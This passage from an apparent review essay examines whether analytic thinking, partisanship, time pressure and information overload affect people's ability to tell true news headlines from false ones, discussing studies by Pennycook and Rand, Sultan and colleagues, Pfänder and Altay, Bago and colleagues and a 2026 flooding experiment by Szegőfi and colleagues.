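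In both studies, people with higher test scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The correlation between score and discernment was .27 in the first study and .22 in the second. If both measures followed bell curves, a correlation of .27 would mean that about 59% of people with above-average scores also had above-average discernment, compared with 41% of those with below-average scores.

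High scorers also gave lower ratings to false headlines that suited their own side, the opposite of what Kahan's account predicts. Regardless of score, people believed headlines more when they suited their side, but were also better at telling true from false among those headlines, by 0.32 standard deviations in the first study and 0.18 in the second. Pennycook and Rand concluded that belief in fake news comes from too little reasoning rather than from partisan reasoning.

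They then looked at which headlines reflective people judged differently, using another group's ratings of how likely each headline was to be true. High scorers believed the implausible headlines less than low scorers did, and the plausible ones somewhat more. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of the test score was about .8 among both Clinton and Trump supporters. Which party the headline favoured made no significant difference.

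This suggests that reflective people compare a story with what they already know and take a mismatch seriously. That works well against much of the fake news on social media, whose makers want attention and don't mind if it sounds far-fetched. It should work less well against a dull invented story about a council budget, and it could even lead a reflective reader to reject a true story that sounds absurd. Pennycook and Rand used few highly plausible headlines, and the relationship was weak among those above the midpoint of the scale (.30, p = .086).

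*Hungarian, lazy, and biased* (2023) repeated the first study with a representative sample of Hungarians. Analytic people were again better at recognising false headlines, whether they supported the government or the opposition, and were no more inclined than others to believe false headlines that suited their politics.

### Slanted headlines

Partisans may find it easier to defend a slanted report of a real event than a completely invented story. *Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) therefore added headlines from strongly partisan websites such as Daily Kos and Breitbart. One headline, which began "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox", referred to a real interview but left out what Trump had said.

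About half of their 1,973 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, and the others came from Lucid, a survey service that matches its samples to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. Everyone saw ten false, ten slanted and ten true headlines. A random half said whether each headline described a real event in an accurate and unbiased way, and the other half said whether they would share it.

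The next table gives the correlations between test scores and belief for the two kinds of headline on which the accounts make different predictions. Kahan's account predicts positive correlations in the first two columns and negative correlations in the last two.

| | Clinton supporters, false and pro-Democrat | Trump supporters, false and pro-Republican | Clinton supporters, true and pro-Republican | Trump supporters, true and pro-Democrat |
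|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand, first study | −.25 | −.08 | −.03 | .15 |
| Pennycook and Rand, second study | −.20 | −.14 | .04 | −.01 |
| Ross and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | −.36 | −.35 | .24 | −.21 |
| Ross and colleagues, Lucid | −.21 | −.11 | .12 | −.07 |

More reflective people were generally less likely to believe false headlines that suited them. All eight correlations are negative, though two of those for Trump supporters (−.08 and −.11) could be due to chance. The results for unwelcome true headlines are mixed. As Kahan's account predicts, reflective Trump supporters on Mechanical Turk in 2018 were less likely than other Trump supporters to believe true headlines that suited Democrats, and more likely to believe true ones that suited Republicans (.22).

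Even so, these Trump supporters were better than others at telling true from false among pro-Democrat headlines, because they rejected the false ones even more strongly (−.50). If discernment is measured by subtracting ratings of false headlines from ratings of true ones, people can therefore score higher while also being more suspicious of everything from the other side.

The results for slanted headlines also gave some support to the idea of partisan reasoning. Clinton supporters with higher scores were more likely to reject slanted pro-Republican headlines (−.26 and −.25 in the two samples), but their scores made little difference to how they judged slanted pro-Democrat ones (−.04 and −.10).

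Ross and colleagues accept that the results for Republicans are compatible with Kahan's account. They suggest several explanations, including the headlines they chose and differences between libertarians and other Republicans. They also consider a milder form of motivated reasoning, in which political loyalty stops analytic thinking from helping but does not make it a disadvantage. Differences in what people already believe could have the same effect. But they hold that reasoning helps more than it hurts when people judge headlines.

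The advantage was smaller for sharing. On Mechanical Turk, people with high scores were less willing to share false and slanted headlines, but in most cases also less willing to share true ones. Among Trump supporters, analytic thinking had little consistent relationship with sharing true headlines rather than false ones. Someone who rarely posts political news spreads little fake news, whether or not they are good at choosing what to share.

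### Whole articles

A headline gives a careful reader little to examine. Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility*, showed undergraduates in Florida twelve full-length articles, six real and six fake, each for at least a minute. They ran the experiment with 292 students and repeated it with 357.

They also varied the apparent source of the articles. For some students, every article appeared to come from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* or NPR. For the others, the same articles appeared to come from True Pundit, Red State or Conservative Daily News, which other students had rated as much less credible. As in the 1981 persuasion experiment about the final exam, this let them see who judged by the content and who by the source's name.

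In both experiments, students with higher test scores were better at spotting fake articles but no better at recognising real ones. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report that a further analysis allowing for response bias did not support the explanation that these students simply called more articles fake.

The name of the source mattered only in the second experiment, and only for real articles. Students with low scores recognised more of them when they carried a credible name, which fits the elaboration likelihood model. But the students were not detectably worse at spotting fake articles under the name of a respected newspaper than under that of True Pundit, although a forged name is supposed to be one of the main ways shortcuts let fake news through.

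### What else the test might measure

A correlation of .27 means that test scores account for only about 7% of the differences in discernment between people. Pennycook and Rand reply that a correlation of this size is normal for research on individual differences, where a common guideline treats .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large. That is a fair answer to the charge that the finding is trivial, but factors other than test scores still account for most of the differences in how well people judge news.

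Critics have also questioned the test. One objection is that regular participants on Mechanical Turk may have seen the bat-and-ball problem many times. Pennycook and Rand cite an analysis of more than 2,500 people and 17 outcomes, in which previous exposure never significantly weakened the test's predictions. A harder objection is that the test may measure numerical ability or intelligence, not the willingness to reflect. They answer that scores still predict outcomes such as religious belief after researchers allow for these abilities, but accept that their own studies can't separate willingness from ability. The difference matters because it is probably easier to persuade people to check a story than to make them better at reasoning.

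Persuasion researchers measured the need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thought. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* (2026) notes that in some studies this trait also had a limited or inconsistent relationship with susceptibility to misinformation once researchers accounted for general cognitive ability.

Knowledge could also explain the link. One of the false headlines in Pennycook and Rand's first study announced that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted the authority to remove Trump from office. A reader who knows that courts can't remove a president can reject this without any unusual reflection. When Pennycook and Rand controlled for age, gender, education and conservatism, the relationship between test scores and discernment fell only from .27 to .22 in the first study and from .22 to .19 in the second. It also survived when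 they left out headlines that people remembered seeing. But they did not test political knowledge directly, and age and education are crude stand-ins for it.

Reflective people may also resist fake news partly because they are harder to convince in general. Batailler and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate this tendency from the ability to tell true from false, and Sultan and colleagues summarised the results in their 2022 paper on time pressure. People who scored higher on analytic thinking were better at telling true from false, but they were also more inclined to call headlines false. Part of their success with fake news therefore came from caution, which would also lead them to reject some true stories. Batailler and colleagues found no motivated reflection.

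### Does partisanship explain more?

Roozenbeek and colleagues challenged the emphasis on reasoning. They used a standard set of 20 headlines, half of them real and half written by a language model called GPT-2. They compared four predictors of how well people told the two apart:

| Predictor | Correlation with discernment | After correction for unreliable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | .43 | .54 |
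| Conservatism | −.34 | −.37 |
| Skill with numbers | .25 | .42 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | .15 | .22 |

The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. These were .80 for the headline test and .58 for the three reflection questions, so a correlation of .15 becomes .15 / √(.80 × .58) ≈ .22. The correction matters most for skill with numbers, where the reliability was .46 and many people answered every question correctly. When Roozenbeek and colleagues analysed all four predictors together, the reflection test added significantly to the prediction in only one of the eight versions of their survey.

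Roozenbeek and colleagues concluded that bias towards one's own side and partisanship matter more than analytic ability. But neither of their two strongest predictors directly measures bias towards one's own side. The questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking measures whether people agree, for example, that people should look for reasons why they might be wrong. The researchers treat a low score as a sign of this bias, but it could equally mean that someone doesn't value reflection, which would fit Pennycook and Rand's account.

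The result for conservatism is also ambiguous. If liberals and conservatives favoured their own sides equally and were otherwise equally good judges, ideology would not correlate with discernment. The correlation of −.34 therefore shows that conservatives did worse on these headlines, but it doesn't measure how partisan people are. The difference may reflect what each side reads or hears from its politicians. The results held when Roozenbeek and colleagues removed the three false headlines that leaned furthest to the right, so the difference doesn't come only from those three.

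Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured partisan bias directly by asking 274 Democrats and Republicans to judge 80 political headlines, half of them true. They calculated how much lower each person's threshold was for accepting headlines that suited their party. The average difference was 0.66 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 on the same scale for participants' discernment between true and false headlines. So whether a headline suited people's politics affected their answers at least as much as whether it was true.

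Scores on the reflection test correlated with discernment at .30, close to Pennycook and Rand's figure, and with partisan bias at .11, which was not significant. Open-minded thinkers also had better discernment but showed no less partisan bias, which is evidence against treating the questionnaire as a measure of bias. In a second study, about COVID-19 vaccines, people with high reflection scores were again better at telling true from false. Across both studies, none of the 15 traits that Hubeny and colleagues measured had a robust relationship with partisan bias.

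So partisan bias can be strong even if a lack of reflection doesn't cause it. A reader who reasons well may still give her own party the benefit of the doubt.

### Pooling 31 experiments

Each of these studies used its own headlines and participants. To find out what they have in common, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, collected the original answers from 31 US experiments and analysed all 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in a single signal detection model. An ordinary meta-analysis combines only published results, which researchers have often calculated in different ways.

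People judged 68% of the headlines correctly, and did about equally well with true and false ones. Average discernment was 1.19 standard deviations, and there was no general tendency to believe or to doubt. The most relevant estimates are these:

| | Effect on discernment | Effect on the tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher analytic thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (may be zero) | +0.10 |
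| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | +0.10 (may be zero) | +0.29 |
| Extra effect of a suitable headline on more analytic people | +0.04 (may be zero) | +0.16 |

Except for party, each effect compares someone one standard deviation above average with someone one standard deviation below. Analytic thinking had the largest effect on discernment. The 0.16 in the last row indicates motivated reflection, meaning that analytic people leaned further towards news that suited them. Pennycook and Rand concluded the opposite, although their data and the pooled data agree on discernment.

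The next table uses the estimates to show which headlines two imaginary readers would accept, which makes it easier to see what the numbers mean for the two accounts. The readers differ in analytic thinking by two standard deviations and are average in other respects. The table leaves out the two effects of politics on discernment that may be zero.

| Share of headlines accepted as true | Less analytic reader | More analytic reader |
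|---|---|---|
| True, suits the reader's side | 73% | 79% |
| False, suits the reader's side | 40% | 24% |
| True, suits the other side | 65% | 67% |
| False, suits the other side | 32% | 14% |

The more analytic reader is more partisan by the model's measure, but is much less likely to believe a false story that suits their own side (24% against 40%), because the extra discernment outweighs the extra bias. With true stories that suit the other side, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the more analytic reader is only two percentage points more likely to believe them. This may be why the earlier studies found such inconsistent correlations for unwelcome true headlines.

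Sultan and colleagues recommend caution about motivated reflection. The effect is small, and studies with large, representative samples have failed to find it. Researchers have also tested the idea with different abilities, sometimes skill with numbers and sometimes general intelligence. Hubeny and colleagues' correlation of .11 is inconclusive because a sample of 274 people is not large enough to rule out an effect this small.

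The pooled data also have limitations. Eight of the 31 experiments had no measure of analytic thinking, so Sultan and colleagues filled in the average for those participants. About half of the experiments had no record of which party each headline favoured, so the team used the language model GPT-4 to classify the headlines. Its classifications matched human ones 88% of the time. Nearly all the experiments showed equal numbers of true and false headlines, a very different mix from what people see online.

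The result for education attracted the most attention. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the study, *Educated but easily fooled?*, states that educated people are just as likely to fall for misinformation as others. The estimate for education is close to zero, but it comes from a model that also includes analytic thinking, so it compares people with different amounts of education who score equally on the reflection test. If education improves people's reasoning, or if good reasoners stay in education longer, much of the difference between graduates and others would show up in the estimate for analytic thinking. In both of Pennycook and Rand's studies, people with more education had somewhat better discernment (a correlation of .13). A fairer conclusion is that years of schooling add little to what the reflection test already predicts.

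Familiarity, not reflection, had the strongest effect in the analysis. In the six experiments where participants were asked whether they remembered seeing a headline before, they were much more inclined to call it true if they did (+1.03), whether or not it was true. A busy feed that repeats the same claim gives readers this cue even when no one has forged a logo.

### Believing too much or too little

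Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. The average was in this direction in every country. Among participants whose individual answers were available, about 80% rated true news higher than false news. The results held when Pfänder and Altay used signal detection measures for the studies that allowed it.

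Pfänder and Altay found that people wrongly doubted true news more often than they believed false news. They measured this lean towards doubt as the difference between the two error rates. If people accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, they are wrong about 50% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones, so the lean is 30 percentage points. Across all the studies, the lean towards doubt was 0.32 standard deviations.

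Sultan and colleagues found no such lean, which may be partly because of how answers were recorded. They converted every answer to "true" or "false". In Pfänder and Altay's data, the lean was about 0.5 on a four-point scale, 0.2 with yes-or-no answers, and practically zero on a seven-point scale. People also doubted headlines more when they came with a picture, as they do on Facebook.

Politics affected doubt much more than discernment, the ability to tell true news from false. People showed no clear lean with news that suited their side, but leaned towards doubt by about 0.6 with news that suited the other side, although their discernment was no worse. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023) describes a similar pattern for claims by politicians, where a match with people's own politics raised belief far more than discernment. So partisans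 typically seem to err by being too suspicious of the other side, rather than too trusting of their own.

This affects how much reasoning can protect people. Suppose that a feed contains 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and that the two imaginary readers judge them as they would judge headlines in an experiment. The less analytic reader, who accepts 69% of true stories and 36% of false ones, believes about 2 false stories and wrongly doubts 29 true ones. The more analytic reader, who accepts 74% of true stories and 19% of false ones, believes about 1 false story and doubts 25 true ones. Almost all of both readers' mistakes are doubts about true news. For this reason, Pfänder and Altay argue that there may be more to gain from helping people accept reliable news than from making them more suspicious.

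The two meta-analyses differ on whether people judge headlines better when they can see the source. Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in experiments that showed the source (+0.44), especially among Republicans, which suggests that people use this shortcut sensibly. Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference, and their estimate was negative (−0.22). Both compared experiments that also differed in other respects, so neither result shows what adding a source to the same headlines would do.

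Pfänder and Altay name two reasons why people may do worse outside these experiments. Asking participants whether a headline is accurate draws their attention to accuracy, which they may not be thinking about as they scroll. Researchers also usually take false headlines from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream newspapers, which may make the two easier to tell apart. In three of the papers, researchers instead collected new headlines automatically as media outlets published them. The 10,170 Americans in these studies had lower discernment than average and leaned towards believing headlines.

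The choice of headlines may also affect the results for analytic thinking. In Pennycook and Rand's studies, reflective people had their clearest advantage with implausible headlines. If fact-checkers tend to pick flagrantly false stories, the usual experiments contain many headlines on which reflection helps most and too few believable false ones, on which it may help little.

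## From 2017: does overload itself worsen judgement?

Reflective people judge headlines better than others, but we can't infer much from this about how a crowded feed affects either group. To find out, researchers have to change the conditions in which people read, for example by shortening the reading time, giving readers something else to remember, or adding more posts. The best-known study of overload and fake news had no human readers, so it did none of these.

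### A model of a crowded feed

Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, simulated a social network to see whether good posts beat bad ones when users can only look at a few. The network had 1,000 simulated users, each connected to about 20 others. Every post had a quality between 0 and 1, which could stand for its truthfulness, its originality or anything else that makes people want to share it. The program repeated these steps many times:

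1. It picked a user at random.
2. With a probability called μ, the user wrote a new post of random quality.
3. Otherwise the user reshared one of the α most recent posts in their feed, and better posts had a proportionally higher chance of being picked.
4. The post went to the top of the feeds of everyone connected to that user, and the oldest post dropped out of any feed that now held more than α.

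Suppose a feed holds one post of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.3, and the user picks a post with probability proportional to its quality. The user picks the better one 75% of the time (0.9 / 1.2). If the feed holds three copies of the poorer post, the chance falls to 50% (0.9 / 1.8). If the user sees only the two latest posts and the better one is third, the user can't pick it. So even users who prefer quality may pick a worse post because it has many copies or because the better one is out of sight.

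Qiu and colleagues called μ the information load and α the user's attention. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the network sorted good posts from bad. It compares the ranking of posts by quality with their ranking by number of shares, and is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the simulations, τ fell as the load rose and as attention shrank.

"Information load" has an unusual meaning here. A higher μ makes a larger share of posts new, but it doesn't put more posts in anyone's feed, because one user posts at every step whatever the value of μ. With more new posts, each has fewer chances to be reshared. At μ = 1 nobody reshares anything, so quality can't matter. A real user would probably say they were overloaded because there were too many posts, whether or not the posts were new.

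The simulated users also never become worse judges. Filippo Menczer, who led the project, told the journalist Nsikan Akpan that individuals don't so much lose the ability to tell good information from bad as belong to a system that can't do it. Akpan (2017), in *Study retracted*, reports this explanation alongside a looser one, that people become too distracted to check facts. Only the first describes the model. Even a flawless version of the model would therefore show how crowded feeds can spread bad posts, not that overload harms anyone's judgement.

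### Two errors and a retraction

To apply the model to real networks, Qiu and colleagues estimated load and attention from social media data. They based load on a million Twitter users, whose posts were original rather than reshared about 75% of the time on average. They based attention on about ten million scrolling sessions on the blogging site Tumblr, counting how often a user scrolled and then stopped for at least a second. The average was 14 stops. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2017 and covered by dozens of news outlets, concluded that under these conditions low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality information.

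Lee reports in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that in spring 2018 one of the researchers discovered errors in the calculations. The journal retracted the paper on 7 January 2019 at the researchers' request. Motherboard, a technology news site that had covered the original study, quotes the two reasons given in the retraction notice: a software bug had produced an incorrect value, and the researchers had used the wrong data in the model. Masterson, in *Fake news journal paper revealed as fake news*, adds that the bug affected the figure for discriminative power (the network's ability to sort good posts from bad) in one graph. When the researchers used the right data, high-quality posts spread more often and more widely than low-quality ones.

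The revised text keeps the general finding that both overload and limited attention make a network worse at sorting posts by quality. It replaces the conclusion about real networks with the claim that high-quality information has "little advantage". The new figure for τ is about 0.17. If we ignore ties, this means that the better of two randomly chosen posts gets more shares about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if quality made no difference. "Little advantage" is hard to reconcile with Masterson's account, in which good posts did far better, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Most of the loss comes from differences between users. If every user had the average load and attention, τ would be about 70% of its maximum. But a few users who look at hardly anything lower it a lot, and users who scroll for a long time can't make up for them.

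Qiu and colleagues also compared how 1,125 real articles spread on Facebook. The articles came from Emergent, a project that tracked rumours in 2014 and 2015. Articles spreading false claims were as likely to go viral as articles debunking them or supporting true ones. The errors in the simulation don't affect this comparison. But reporters chose the claims because they were circulating as rumours, so the sample leaves out ordinary true news that nobody disputes. The comparison also doesn't show that overload caused this result.

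Menczer told Lee that finite attention was important but did not seem sufficient, at least in this model, to explain why misinformation goes viral. A later model from his group, in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2019), adds fake accounts run by people who want to lower the quality of what others see. Their manipulation was enough to stop the network from favouring good posts. If that model is right, limited attention does the most damage when somebody exploits it.

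### People who say they are overloaded

Surveys involve real people, but they can measure overload only as a feeling. In *Antecedents and Consequences of Information Overload in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hong and Kim (2020) surveyed 627 residents of Seoul in March 2020, when news about the virus dominated every channel. People who felt more overloaded reported more heuristic processing and less systematic processing. This closely matches the claim that overload leads people to use shortcuts, a prediction Hong and Kim took from Chaiken's model.

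Other surveys measure sharing. Ying, Gong and Apuke (2025), in *Social media fatigue and the circulation of fake news*, analysed 1,200 responses to an online questionnaire. People who reported more information overload also reported more social media fatigue, and people with more fatigue shared more fake news. Fatigue "totally mediated" the link, meaning overload had no remaining relationship with sharing once the analysis accounted for fatigue.

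Everyone answered all the questions at about the same time, so the survey can't show whether overload came first, tiring people and making them careless. Someone who forwards every alarming story may get more replies and alerts, and feel overloaded as a result. Or heavy use may make people both feel overloaded and share more fake news. If 5% of all posts are false and everyone shares one post in 20 without checking it, someone who sees 400 posts a day shares 20, including one false one on average. Someone who sees 40 posts shares two, and a false one only every ten days or so. The heavy user will probably feel more overloaded and shares ten times as much fake news, although the two are equally careless. Ying and colleagues found that excessive use was the main cause of fatigue.

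The survey answers are also unreliable. People who shared a false story and still believe it can't report that they shared fake news. And people are bad at noticing when they use shortcuts, so a respondent in Seoul who felt confused may have assumed she had been skimming.

*Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) measures overload from posts on Reddit, a discussion site, rather than from questionnaires. It uses an index of inequality and software that sorts posts by topic. This avoids relying on self-report but doesn't establish cause. During a pandemic, posts and false claims could both increase because the virus is frightening and still poorly understood.

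### A rushed answer and a considered one

Experiments can show cause because researchers decide who has to hurry. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge each headline twice. For the first answer, participants had seven seconds to say whether the headline described a real event accurately, while remembering a pattern of five dots on a four-by-four grid. Then they saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and nothing to remember. A comparison group answered only once, without either constraint.

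The study had 1,635 participants from Mechanical Turk, 623 in a pilot with politically neutral headlines and 1,012 in the main experiment with political ones. Each participant in the main experiment saw 16 headlines, half of them false. The set favoured Democrats and Republicans equally.

When people reconsidered, they believed false headlines less, and their belief in true ones hardly changed. Their odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third, so someone who accepted 35% of false headlines in a hurry would accept about 27% after thinking again. The result was similar for neutral headlines.

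The experiment also tested Kahan's idea that people use reasoning to defend their side. If he is right, thinking longer should lead people to rate headlines that suit their side as more accurate and those that don't as less accurate. Thinking longer made participants' judgements more accurate but not more partisan. They rated headlines that suited their side as more accurate by about the same margin in both answers (the estimated change was 0.004, with a range from −0.16 to 0.17).

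The finding that deliberation doesn't affect belief in true headlines depends on which answers one compares. Bago and colleagues also compared the rushed answers with those of a group that was never rushed. Rushed participants again believed false headlines more, whichever party the headlines favoured, but they were also less likely to believe true headlines that favoured the opposing party. This second result, which is not reflected in the paper's title, means that hurry can make partisans reject real news.

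Hasty judgements also had a lasting effect. Even after reconsidering, participants were worse at judging neutral headlines and those that favoured the other party than the group that had answered only once, with unlimited time. This was not true of headlines that favoured the participants' own party. Someone who dismisses a story as nonsense while scrolling may still be influenced by that judgement when they look at it again more calmly.

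The design has a large gap because it always combined the time limit with the dot pattern, so we can't tell how much harm either did alone. These are different problems in ordinary life. A commuter with one stop to go has little time, while a parent reading as a child talks to her has plenty of time but divided attention.

### Time pressure alone

Sultan and colleagues left out the memory task in their 2022 experiment on time pressure. They randomly assigned 378 Americans to judge each headline within six seconds and 382 others to take as long as they liked. Everyone judged 16 true and 16 false headlines and earned five pence for each correct answer.

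People without a time limit were right 72.7% of the time and people with one 69.6%, or one extra mistake per 32 headlines. With a time limit, discernment fell from 1.44 to 1.17 standard deviations. Both groups leaned about equally towards calling headlines false, so hurried people made more mistakes on both true and false headlines.

This differs somewhat from what Bago and colleagues found when they compared each person's two answers. Imagine a reader who accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones when she has time. If she behaves like Sultan's participants, a deadline might change these figures to 67% and 33%. If she behaves like Bago's, they might become 70% and 36%. She gets worse at telling true from false in both cases, but she becomes more credulous only in the second. This matters for Gilbert's claim that busy people tend to believe what they read. The memory task might explain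 the difference, since Gilbert's experiments also used a competing task, but nobody has tested this by running the two designs side by side with the same headlines.

Time pressure can also help test what the Cognitive Reflection Test measures. If high scorers judge headlines better because they think longer, a deadline should remove most of their advantage. Sultan and colleagues found that a deadline made no detectable difference to that advantage. In Bago's experiment, high scorers had a larger advantage after reconsidering, but they were already ahead in their rushed answers. So at least part of their advantage seems to be available within six or seven seconds, perhaps because they know more.

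A six-second countdown is artificial pressure, as Sultan and colleagues acknowledge, because no social media site has one. Users decide how long to spend on each post and can slow down for one that matters.

### Seven seconds on a phone

In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) studied the effect of a time limit outside the laboratory. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three notifications a day on their phones, each leading to a news item that the German broadcaster Tagesschau or the BBC had just published. Participants saw the original, a paraphrase or a false version. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and false versions automatically, whereas most headline studies take their false items from fact-checkers.

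In a random half of cases, the item disappeared after seven seconds. Participants could then take as long as they liked to rate how likely it was to be accurate, from 1 to 5. In the other half, the text stayed on the screen beside the questions.

Participants rated true news much the same with and without a limit on reading time, but they rated false news 0.22 points higher with the limit. The gap between true and false news was about 1.09 points without the limit, so the limit closed about a quarter of it. Under the limit, participants gave false items fewer ratings of "extremely unlikely" and more of every other rating, including "extremely likely", so they did not simply become less sure.

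There is a simpler explanation for some of this apparent rise in belief. The items had a headline and up to three sentences. At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a participant could read only about 28 words in seven seconds. She may never have reached the false detail, or may have forgotten it by the time the questions appeared, and so judged an item that sounded like ordinary news from a broadcaster. Failing to notice a false claim is different from reading it and being too busy to reject it, and may well be the more common failure in a feed.

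The reading limit had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share the news, though they were willing to share only 11% of true items and 7% of false ones. After learning that an item was false, people were more likely to follow the link to the original story if their reading had been limited, perhaps because they wanted to see what they had missed. Participants also reported noise, distractions and the presence of other people, but Shevchenko and colleagues highlight links with the readers' own characteristics. People who knew more about digital media gave false news lower ratings, and more dogmatic people gave it higher ones.

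The participants were nearly all young women at one university, and they learned after every item whether it was true. After forty rounds, they may have become more alert than other phone users. If so, hurried reading could affect other users more.

### One accurate post and five false ones

None of these experiments changed the number of posts, which is what most people mean by information overload. In November 2026, Szegőfi, Altay and Heintz reported two experiments that did, in *‘Flooding’ using disinformation*. Flooding means filling an information environment with many conflicting claims so that reliable ones are hard to identify. Propagandists who use it succeed if people give up on finding the truth, even if no one believes a particular falsehood.

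The researchers recruited 2,607 Americans and showed them posts that looked like they were from X. One experiment used posts about sunscreen, and the other used posts about genetically modified (GM) food. Both groups saw one accurate post, but the control group saw one inaccurate post and the flooded group saw five. Accurate posts always came from people with relevant jobs, such as dermatologists, and inaccurate ones came from people without, such as lifestyle coaches.

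Participants then rated the accuracy of the accurate post and one inaccurate post on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant "I don't know". Their agreement with the statement "I find it difficult to figure out what's going on with sunscreens" (or GM food) was the measure of felt overload. Before and after seeing the posts, they said whether they thought sunscreen (or GM food) was safe.

Much of the psychology of belief, including Gilbert's work, suggests that people with no mental capacity left will believe whatever they read. Szegőfi and colleagues expected the opposite. On their account, epistemic vigilance, the mental capacities people use to assess what others tell them, responds to too much conflicting information by shutting out new information. People conclude that working out the truth isn't worth the effort, as in the theory of rational inattention, and stop updating their beliefs. Reliable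 posts would then lose credibility, and false posts wouldn't gain any.

| | If overloaded people believe more | If overloaded people stop listening | Sunscreen | GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the accurate post | Same or higher | Lower | −0.22 (p = .016) | −0.15 (p = .062) |
| Rating of an inaccurate post | Higher | Same | +0.23 (p = .008) | +0.11 (p = .228) |
| Felt overload | Higher | Higher | +0.52 (p < .001) | +0.21 (p = .018) |
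| Attitude to the product | Less favourable | Less favourable | +0.14 (p = .001) | −0.17 for eating it, −0.19 for the environment (both p < .001) |

The last two columns show the differences between the flooded and control groups, in points on the seven-point scale. Felt overload rose in both experiments. On sunscreen, the accurate post lost credibility and the inaccurate ones gained some, so the gap between them shrank from 1.52 points to 1.07. An additional analysis, which the researchers had planned to run only if the main effects were significant, confirmed that discernment had fallen (p < .001).

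On GM food, the drop for accurate posts was 0.15 points, which missed the usual threshold for significance. But it was close to the 0.22-point drop in the other experiment, and the two results don't really disagree. When Szegőfi and colleagues accounted for participants' prior views of GM food, the drop was 0.18 points and significant (p = .012). The gap between accurate and inaccurate posts also shrank, from 0.62 points to 0.34, but they didn't test this change because the separate effects had not reached significance.

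They interpret the adjusted result as a sign that flooding made people worse at recognising accurate posts even if they had favoured GM food from the beginning. The published figures don't establish this. The analysis estimates the effects of prior attitude and flooding, but has no term for how the two interact. It shows that flooding lowered ratings on average among people with similar attitudes, but not whether it affected supporters more or less than sceptics.

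Contrary to both forecasts, people who had seen five misleading posts about sunscreen became slightly more convinced than the control group that it is safe and important. Most participants already approved of sunscreen (5.76 out of 7), and odd claims from lifestyle coaches may have reminded them why. Szegőfi and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make an existing dispute look hopeless than to create a new one, which would explain why flooding hurt attitudes to GM food but not to sunscreen. This is a reasonable guess, but two topics are too few to test it.

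### Believing more or listening less

The results don't fully fit either forecast. A tendency to believe whatever they read doesn't explain why people found the accurate posts less credible, and a tendency to stop listening doesn't explain why they found the inaccurate posts about sunscreen more credible. The changes for accurate and inaccurate posts almost cancel out (−0.22 and +0.23 for sunscreen, −0.15 and +0.11 for GM food). The flooded group believed about as much as the control group but was worse at choosing what to believe, as Sultan and colleagues also found under time pressure.

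The data count more heavily against general credulity. However, someone who believed five warnings about GM food would have good reason to doubt the one reassuring post, so credulity could also lower that post's rating. On sunscreen, though, people who believed the five misleading posts should have become less favourable to it, but the group as a whole became more favourable. In experiments by Bago and colleagues and by Shevchenko and colleagues, people did believe more false news under pressure, but those experiments limited reading or attention and showed each headline alone, with nothing to contradict it.

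The evidence that people stop listening is weaker than the evidence that they become less discerning. Szegőfi and colleagues describe their results as suggestive and note that they didn't measure disengagement. Participants had to rate the posts to finish the survey, so they couldn't skip them. A better test would measure how long people read, or whether they look for more information afterwards. There is some evidence of withdrawal outside the laboratory. According to *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, an analysis of chats on the streaming site Twitch found that the average user began to post less once messages arrived faster than 30 a second. But people who post less may still be reading, even though no one can read every message at that speed.

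It's also doubtful that six posts overload anybody. A person can read six short posts in a minute or two, and the statement used to measure overload is about whether a topic is hard to figure out, which is closer to confusion. Someone who reads five claims that clash with an expert's may be confused without having too much to process. Doubt can even be sensible, since a reader who knows nothing else about GM food has just learned that five people out of six seem worried about it.

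### What each experiment changed

"Overload" covers at least four conditions that can occur separately: a large amount of information, too little time, a competing task, and sources that contradict one another. The next table shows which of these conditions each study changed and whether the study measured how much people relied on cues.

| | What changed | Whose influence as a cue it measured |
|---|---|---|
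| Qiu and colleagues | Share of posts that are new, and number of posts a user can see (simulated) | None, since simulated users judge quality directly |
| Bago and colleagues | Time to answer and a memory task, always together | Political fit |
| Sultan and colleagues (2022) | Time to answer | Political fit and familiarity |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | Time to read, and whether the text stayed in view | Familiarity, but not whether the time limit changed its influence |
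| Szegőfi and colleagues | Number of posts, share of false posts and amount of conflict, always together | None, since job titles were the same in both groups |

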